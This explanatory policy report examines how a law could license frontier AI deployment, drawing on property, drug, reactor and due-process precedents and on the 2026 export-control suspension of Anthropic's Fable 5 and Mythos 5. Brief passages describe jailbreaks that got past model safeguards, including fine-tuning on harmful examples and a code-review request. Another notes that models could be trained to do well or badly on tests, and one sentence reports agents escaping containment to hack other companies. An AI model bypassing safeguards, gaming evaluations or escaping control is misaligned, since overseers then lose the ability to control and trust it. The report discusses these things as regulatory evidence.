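Congress was more explicit in 1990, when it created a market in sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave power plants allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the program. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* calls an allowance a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and Congress preserved the United States' power to end or limit allowances.

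Apart from that disclaimer, an allowance works much like property. Existing plants received allowances free and could keep receiving them after shutting down, while most new plants had to buy theirs. From 2000, Congress capped the yearly total for power plants at 8.9 million tons. A plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances to anyone or save them for a later year. Banks and brokers traded allowances, and in 2005 the price rose above $1,200.

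That year EPA issued a rule that would make power plants in eastern states surrender two old allowances for every ton. In North Carolina v. EPA (2008), a federal appeals court held that the agency had no power to do this. Congress had preserved the power of the United States to limit allowances, but the court found no statute that gave this power to EPA. A legislature that wants an agency to revoke a right therefore has to give the agency that power as well as declare the right revocable.

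The allowances lost their value anyway. The court left the 2005 rule in place until EPA could replace it. The 2011 replacement required new allowances and gave companies no credit for the old ones they had saved. By 2012 an old allowance sold for less than a dollar. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) attributes the market's collapse to this series of rules and court decisions. The government had imposed a stricter requirement that the old allowances could not satisfy, but it had not revoked them.

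The same thing could happen to a deployment license. If Congress promised not to revoke a license for five years but let an agency raise the license's security standards each year, the developer might still have to stop selling its model. The promise would protect the developer only if it also limited new conditions.

### Drugs and nuclear reactors

Drug approval is a closer precedent for AI because drug companies make the products they ask permission to sell. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier models in a similar way, recounts that the company had tested the medicine's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and that more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could go ahead if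 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

Congress listed the grounds for withdrawing a drug approval, such as new evidence that the drug is unsafe, and required notice and the chance of a hearing. It did not declare that an approval is not property. The health secretary can suspend an approval at once for an imminent hazard to public health, but must then offer a quick hearing. An approval has no expiry date, and its holder can sell it if they notify the FDA.

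These protections can keep a doubtful drug on the market for years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and on condition that its maker run a larger trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, and in 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on sale until 2023. Makena was ineffective rather than obviously deadly, so the delay shows how long full procedure can take in an ordinary case. Three years would be too long to wait if a model appeared to help people build weapons.

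In 1946, Congress reserved ownership of nuclear reactor fuel, and of nearly all facilities for producing it, to the government. Private companies could not apply for licenses to run reactors until Congress allowed it in 1954. A license lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. The holder needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent to transfer it, and Congress made every license subject to later changes in the law and the agency's rules. Even so, the commission has renewed most of the licenses for reactors now running, companies buy and sell whole plants, and owners and their lenders plan on renewal.

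| Right | Holder | Duration | Can the holder sell it? | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast license | Station owner | Up to eight years, with renewal if the station meets the conditions | Yes, if the FCC approves the buyer | Expiry, refusal to renew, or revocation on listed grounds |
| Sulfur dioxide allowance | A power plant's owner or anyone who buys it | Until used | Yes, freely | Use, or termination by the United States |
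| Drug approval | Company that applied, or its successor | No fixed term | Yes, on notice to the FDA | Withdrawal on listed grounds, or suspension for an imminent hazard |
| Reactor license | Plant's owner or operator | Up to 40 years, renewable | Yes, with the commission's consent | Expiry, suspension or revocation |

### Reich's argument for a new kind of property

Judges once thought the government could withdraw whatever it had chosen to give. In Barsky v. Board of Regents (1954), the Supreme Court upheld New York's six-month suspension of a doctor who had refused to hand his political group's records to a congressional committee. The Court described medical practice as a privilege that the state grants on its own terms. In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), it let the government stop the pension of a man deported for once belonging to the Communist Party, though he had paid Social Security taxes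 for 19 years. Congress had reserved the right to change the program, and the majority thought workers' claims to benefits could not have the same protection as ordinary property.

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, attacked this way of thinking in *The New Property* (1964). He pointed out that Americans increasingly depended on the government for benefits, jobs, contracts, broadcasting channels and licenses to work. Private property had traditionally given people some independence from officials, who could not take a farmer's land because of the farmer's opinions. A doctor or a pensioner who depended on a revocable privilege lacked that independence. Reich wanted the law to give these holdings some of the protection it gave to land. Before taking one away, officials would need a reason connected to its purpose and would have to follow fair procedures.

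Frontier developers are far richer than the people Reich worried most about, but they too could become dependent on the government. If an agency could end any deployment license at will, officials could use that power to demand things unrelated to safety, such as political favors or better terms for the government's own purchases. Before the June cut-off, the Pentagon had quarreled with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. A developer in such a dispute might give way if the government could also stop its sales to everyone else.

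Making licenses as secure as Reich wanted risks making them too hard to challenge or revoke. Broadcasters gained much of that security, so rivals could no longer ask the FCC to compare their applications with the incumbent's at renewal. Taxi medallions, which began as cheap permits and became expensive investments, raised similar difficulties. If the law treated deployment licenses like land, it would protect developers from political pressure, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to remove from the market. Reich's demand for relevant reasons and a fair procedure is easier to accept than a general rule that a license must last.

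### When does a license become an entitlement?

The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". In 1972 the Supreme Court decided that government benefits could count as property for this purpose, but it did not go as far as Reich. David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a state university in Wisconsin, and the university declined to rehire him without giving a reason. In Board of Regents v. Roth, the Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if he has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, which requires more than a need, a desire or a hope. The claim must come from an existing source such as a statute, a contract or a settled understanding. Roth had no such claim to another year, because his contract covered only one and no law entitled him to be rehired.

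On the same day, in Perry v. Sindermann, the Court gave a different answer to a teacher who had worked in the Texas state college system for ten years. His college had no formal tenure, but its official guide told teachers to feel that they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court held that he should have a chance to prove that this amounted to a promise. An AI agency could create entitlements in the same way. If it announced that it would renew every license whose holder passed the yearly tests, a developer that passed them could argue that renewal was no longer up to the agency.

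What matters most is how much discretion the law leaves to officials. In Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005), the Supreme Court repeated that a person has no entitlement to a benefit that officials may grant or refuse as they choose. Congress could therefore write either of these rules:

- The agency may end a license whenever it thinks that the public interest requires it.
- The agency may end a license during its five-year term only if the developer has broken a safety condition or new evidence shows a serious danger.

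Under the first rule, the developer would probably have a liberty to deploy but no entitlement to continue. Under the second, it would have a good claim to an entitlement for five years, but none to a sixth year unless Congress also wrote a rule on renewal. Adding that the license "does not constitute a property right" would strengthen the government's position, especially against a demand for compensation. That wording might not remove the right to fair procedure, because under Roth courts look at the protections the law provides as well as what it calls the license.

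The first rule looks safer for the government, but it may not be available for language models. If the First Amendment applies, it would require clear standards that limit the agency's discretion, and a developer that met those standards would have the basis for an entitlement. Congress could therefore have to create an entitlement even if it didn't want to.

Customers would usually get no entitlement from either rule. A firm may have rebuilt its business around a model, but under Roth its dependence, however great, does not create a right to keep using it. The statute itself would have to grant that right, since a contract with the developer does not ordinarily bind the government. Reich's argument is especially strong here because the people who depend most on a permission may have no legal claim to it.

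### Can Congress also choose the procedure?

In Arnett v. Kennedy (1974), six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected the view that a statute creating an entitlement can also fix the procedure for removing it. Wayne Kennedy, a federal employee in Chicago, had lost his job for publicly accusing his superior of attempted bribery. Under federal law, the government could dismiss him only for good cause, but he had no right to a full hearing until after his dismissal. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and two others, argued that Congress had granted the job security and the limited procedure together, and that Kennedy had to "take the bitter with the sweet". Kennedy lost only because two of the six justices who rejected this reasoning thought the procedure was fair enough.

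The Court settled the question in Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill (1985). James Loudermill, a school security guard, lost his job for not disclosing a felony conviction. Ohio law protected him from dismissal without cause but gave him no chance to respond beforehand. The Court held that a legislature may decide whether to create a property interest, but that the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away. Otherwise, a state could promise to dismiss employees only for cause and then let an official decide that cause existed without hearing from them.

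Rehnquist's position still has defenders. Frank Easterbrook, in *Substance and Due Process* (1982), argued that procedure is part of what a legislature grants, since a right is worth more when it is harder to remove. Legislators who wanted to offer modest job security might offer none if courts required elaborate hearings. Similarly, a Congress that feared long hearings over a dangerous AI model might leave every license to the agency's discretion, and developers would then have less protection than under a compromise with limited hearings.

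That drawback is real but smaller than it looks, because Loudermill required only notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before dismissal, with a fuller hearing later. Congress could meet a similar standard for most models without much delay, and courts have long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. But under Loudermill, if Congress promises a developer that it will lose its license only on listed grounds, it cannot make the agency the sole and final judge of those grounds with no hearing before or after.

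### How far the precedents fit AI models

Spectrum is the weakest analogy for why a government would license models. Two stations on the same frequency can drown each other out, so somebody has to decide which one may broadcast, but developers can sell models at the same time without making each other's unusable. The US government also manages the spectrum as a public resource that no broadcaster made, whereas a developer builds its model with its own staff and money. A law that gave developers the use of their models "but not the ownership" would therefore take far more from them than the radio statute took from broadcasters.

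Congress could avoid this by denying the developer ownership of the license rather than of the model. The developer would keep its weights, its trade secrets and, unless the law also covered internal use, its freedom to run the model itself. It would agree only that its permission to offer the model to others was temporary. Congress has reserved even broader power over undersea telegraph cables since 1921. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendment, modification, etc., of rights granted*, Congress may rescind or change any right acquired under the cable law.

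Free trading in allowances does not fit AI well either. One ton of sulfur dioxide does about the same damage as another, at least when the plants are close together, so it makes sense to let a cleaner plant sell its allowance to a dirtier one. But keeping one company's safe model off the market does not offset the danger of another company's unsafe one. A deployment license should therefore apply to a particular model and developer. If another company bought the model, the agency would need to check that the buyer could keep the weights secure and maintain the safeguards, much as the nuclear regulator checks the buyer of a reactor.

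Drug approval is a closer analogy because an agency judges a private product on evidence that mostly comes from its maker. But a pill's ingredients stay the same after approval, while a developer can change a hosted model overnight or connect it to new tools, so an AI license would have to specify which changes need a new approval. A drug company also gains little from using an unapproved drug itself, so a rule that covers only sales misses little. The same rule for AI would miss developers' internal use of their models.

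The biggest difference is what happens after revocation. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the poisonous medicine, and eventually recovered the 234 gallons that people had not already taken. An agency can get a similar result with a hosted model by ordering the developer to switch it off. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep working, so the decision to license such a model matters much more than the power to revoke the license.

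## How do current laws and proposals define permission to deploy?

As of December 2026, a developer does not usually need a license to release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union. US officials can ask to examine a model before its release, and the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw one already on the market. In China, a company must usually file a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public.

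Five US senators proposed stricter federal control in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have let a new office in the Commerce Department block a model before its release. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The table compares it with four sets of rules now in force.

| Question | US executive order | California | European Union | China | 2024 Senate bill |
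|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Those behind public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations that also have general abilities or a design for certain dangerous fields |
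| What does the government license? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | In effect, the public service and its model | Nothing by name, but an official could prohibit deployment |
| What must the developer do? | If it takes part, give officials access for up to 30 days | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Assess and test the service, then file it | Run a government-designed test and send in the results |
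| How long does permission last? | No permission to expire | No permission to expire | No permission to expire | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| What about modified models? | Not specified | A substantial modification needs a new report | The developer's duties continue through later versions | The company must update its filing | Not specified |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody under the order itself | Nobody under the act itself | The Commission | Internet regulators | A Commerce official, after a review that starts before release |

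### Voluntary review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also help choose these partners. They get the model before the public does, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

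Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May. That version allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web described the 90-day review as mandatory, but BGR's list of notable differences between the two versions does not include a change from mandatory to voluntary review, so it is unclear how much stricter the draft was.

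Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license. He also stated that he did not intend to create a right that anyone could enforce against the government, and he left agencies' existing powers unchanged. A developer that cooperates for the full 30 days therefore gains no immunity from a later restriction. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5 and worked with them on its risks before release, but the Commerce Department still imposed export controls on the model on June 12. The firm doubts that the review is truly voluntary, since a developer that stays out also risks sudden export controls.

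OpenAI agreed to take part within days of the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations, according to press reports cited by HSF Kramer. If the reports are accurate, officials influenced who could use the model without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

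A White House official said the full framework was complete by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a White House meeting on August 4 then agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration planned to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

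Unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". A developer outside the process therefore cannot easily tell whether the framework would cover its next model. The sources also said the framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can undo.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hacking test should be kept secret because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on questions it had seen, but that reason does not apply to the criteria. The paper also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and recommends bringing in federally funded research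 centers as independent assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises more basic concerns: developers may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares it with the pledges President Biden obtained in 2023, but notes that the companies now also promise to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. A company that misses those dates can still release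 its models.

### State disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy a model.

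California does not approve these frameworks, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation if a large developer breaks its own. In effect, the state enforces deployment conditions that the developer writes. For example, a company may have to keep a promise not to release a model until it passes a certain test, but if the test is easy, the state cannot use the act to demand a harder one or to stop the release.

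New York's legislature went further in 2025 with its first version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text closer to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also register with the state, but registration only identifies them to officials, and no official has to judge a model before its release. Illinois requires outside audits, but although auditors can expose a developer's broken promises, they cannot grant or refuse permission to deploy.

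### The European power to withdraw a model

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of training a model past 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will do so. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The article doesn't attach this condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is more drastic. General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to justify a recall where a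 less drastic measure would work.

A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Unless the matter is urgent, the developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. The developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

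A developer in Europe therefore has a liberty to release its model, and the Commission has a power to end that liberty afterwards. This spares most developers any delay, but a dangerous model may be in use while officials are still collecting evidence.

### Filing in China

Under China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. This covers most public chatbots. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can usually register with a local office instead. The regulator counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps by the end of 2024.

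Formally, this is a filing rather than a license, and the older algorithm rules allow companies to file up to ten working days after launch. In practice, a company generally waits for the regulator to accept its filing before opening a chatbot to the public, because officials test the model and can send the application back.

Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should. Many of the forbidden answers are political. The First Amendment would rule out such a test in the United States, so China's experience is better evidence of the speed of prior approval than of what an American safety test could contain.

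If a company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The rules do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

### How the licensing proposals developed

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out three tasks for regulators: write safety standards, make developers report what they are building, and ensure that they comply. They saw licensing as one way to ensure compliance, but would have reserved it for the most dangerous activities, where other methods seemed inadequate. Licensing development as well as deployment could cover models that might be stolen before release.

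*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's 2024 scheme modeled partly on drug approval, turned this idea into a procedure for only the largest projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador acknowledged serious obstacles: a developer might deploy without permission, the available tests might be unreliable, and regulators would have to specify in advance when a model is ready for release.

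Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised deeper doubts about copying drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that the regulated product is hard to define when several companies build, adapt and use the same model. Harm may also spread far beyond the user. A drug trial can estimate how often a treatment causes a given side effect, but regulators may not know which harms to look for in a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore wanted governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests. This advice is sensible for ordinary harms, which give regulators plenty of cases to study, but less helpful for a catastrophe that they have to prevent the first time.

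S. 5616 avoided part of Carpenter and Ezell's problem by listing the harms to test for. The office it proposed would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and could not have required tests for anything else. It would also have measured how far someone could get without a frontier model, to judge how much the model added. After accepting a developer's notice, an official would have had 90 days to complete any review, and could then have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce these risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

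The bill had some important gaps. It did not expressly require a developer to hold back its model during the review, although later regulations might have done so. It gave the office no express power to stop a model that it had already let through, even if new evidence showed that the model was dangerous. It also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which might exclude a model that no one outside the company has yet used. On a literal reading, the bill would have applied to some models only after the release it was supposed to control.

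Since 2023, governments have adopted several parts of these proposals, but not the license. The EU requires evaluations of the most capable models, California requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and US federal officials get early access by agreement. Some 2026 bills and drafts go further. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require authorization to develop certain advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed chartering the company itself and reviewing the charter every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for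 AI Companies* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

### Which models should need permission?

Legislators often use training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the model's training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

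Such a threshold can miss capable models, such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the best models for mathematics and programming. R1 was built from an earlier DeepSeek model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The extra training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

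Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers or letting a model work longer on each question. As chips become cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will also cover more models that are far from the frontier. S. 5616 would have left any correction to Congress, with the Commerce Secretary recommending changes at least every two years. The European Commission can act faster because it can add a model below the threshold based on the model's capabilities or reach. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model should not be covered.

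Another option is to add a financial test. Anthropic has suggested covering developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare universities and small firms, but it would also exempt developers with little money whose models are dangerous.

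Executive Order 14409 relies on capability instead, which is closer to what regulators care about. But nobody can measure what a model can do until the developer has trained at least part of it, and a test of hacking misses a model that is dangerous only in biology. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination. A licensing statute could use compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide which ones need permission. The statute would still need a way to add models like R1.

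### When does an update become a new model?

A workable license has to cover more than one exact set of weights, because otherwise a developer would need new permission to install a repair for a safety fault. But it can't cover everything sold under the model's name, or the developer could swap in a far more capable model without new permission.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treated later versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, so the developer's duties continue as the model changes. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, it generally takes on the duties for its own version. That test is easy to apply, but it measures how much compute the modification used rather than how dangerous the result is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu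 Qi and colleagues broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

California's phrase "substantially modified" could cover such a change, but developers have to guess which modifications count. Under S. 5616, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a very large open model for accountants might have had to run the government's full weapons test before selling it. The bill did not specify whether the original developer needed a new review for each update.

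Some important changes do not affect the weights. For example, a developer can connect a model to a web browser, remove a filter or let the model work unsupervised for a day instead of an hour. US medical device law offers a partial solution. Since 2022, it has allowed a manufacturer to include a plan for future changes in its application and then make those changes without seeking approval again. An AI license could similarly allow security repairs and minor retraining, but require a new review before the developer removes a safeguard or gives the model a dangerous new tool. The agency would still have to trust the developer to recognize which changes need review, or periodically test the model itself.

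### Models that developers keep for themselves

S. 5616 defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could have used a dangerous model for its own research for years without triggering a review. The bill's security standards might have made the model harder to steal, but they would not have limited how the company used it.

A license to deploy does not address an AI agent that escapes while its developer is still training or testing it. This gap is harder to dismiss after the summer Sanger describes, when agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into other companies.

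Existing laws only partly cover internal use. California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, the preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model can stay outside the rules if its developer uses it only in internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a developer's public products may not qualify. The companies that signed the September accord have also made a voluntary promise to announce controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly.

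*Certified Safe* proposes licensing the training run, which would close the gap. However, the regulator would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model, so it could examine the developer's security, staff and testing plans but only guess at the model's abilities. Congress could instead let training go ahead and require permission for continued use once a model showed a dangerous capability, whether or not the developer meant to release it. Officials would then need inspectors or reliable whistleblowers, because nobody outside the company can see how it uses an unreleased model.

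### Objections to licensing

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to their benefit. Critics of AI licensing were suspicious when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favors open models, answered Anderljung and colleagues that year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict control over development would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that the law should regulate harmful uses instead.

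Regulating uses works best when officials can find the user and the harm is small enough to compensate afterwards, so it offers less protection against a stolen model or a biological attack. Howard's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, but the American experience suggests that large companies can gain an advantage even when no license is required. Three large companies commented on the draft voluntary framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers had little part in the preview. A statute would at least have published criteria, and outsiders could challenge the agency in court if it ignored the criteria. Large companies could still lobby for criteria that suited them.

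Delay is a more straightforward problem. Under S. 5616, a developer whose model failed could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Commerce Secretary. The two reviews and the appeal could each have taken up to 90 days, or about nine months in total. In that time, rivals might have released better models, and people defending software would have gone without a useful tool. The bill did not specify what would happen if the office missed its deadline. Congress could follow the drug law of 1938 and let the developer proceed when officials fail to object in time. But the public would then bear the risk when the agency is short of staff, which is most likely when many powerful models are submitted at once.

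Licensing can also keep out new competitors, because a test costs a small firm about as much as a large one. The sponsors of S. 5616 acknowledged this and wrote that new requirements should not bar new entrants. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a safety test costs little compared with training, so it would burden few start-ups that train their own models. The cost would be a greater burden for firms that adapt other companies' models. Exempting small modifications would help them only if legislators could solve the problem that Qi and colleagues found.

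Even a well-designed license depends on officials who can judge a model for themselves. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for the new office, less than the cost of training some frontier models. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, even though, as Sanger points out, Boeing cannot certify its own planes as fit to fly. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI office that had to rely on developers to interpret their own tests would risk the same kind of failure.

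## What happened when the US government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by imposing export controls in a letter to Anthropic. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals, but the department had no AI licensing statute to rely on. The controls lasted 18 days.

### Three days on the market

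Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, the restricted version, had fewer safeguards and went to Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. Lutnick's order did not name Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had shared with selected partners in April.

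Anthropic had previewed Fable 5 to US officials and tested its safeguards with the UK's AI Security Institute. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had even approved the model for launch (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, republished by The Irish Times).

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first, and on June 12 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with US officials, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

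At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He told the company to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly any company incorporated abroad, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff and, for example, to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply.

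Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States. The company disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its other models running.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government and Anthropic described the problem very differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused because it put its product ahead of safety.

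Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. This jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would have to recall every model.

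Anthropic's longer account on June 30 acknowledged that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models.

Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also cannot settle the dispute alone, because Fable 5's underlying model was stronger than the others. Officials had reason to ask whether the same trick could unlock its more dangerous abilities as well as the ordinary ones Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic says the trick did not unlock them. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's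 testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong.

This is hard to reconcile with the department's later defense of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of other parts of the department and mentioned CAISI. CAISI's researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for such a capable model, but nobody outside the government can tell without a published evaluation.

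### How a letter can create a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department ordinarily publishes a list of what it controls, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without prior public comment.

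BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department often followed them with public rules. Lutnick's letter was much broader, covering every foreign customer as well as foreign nationals inside the United States.

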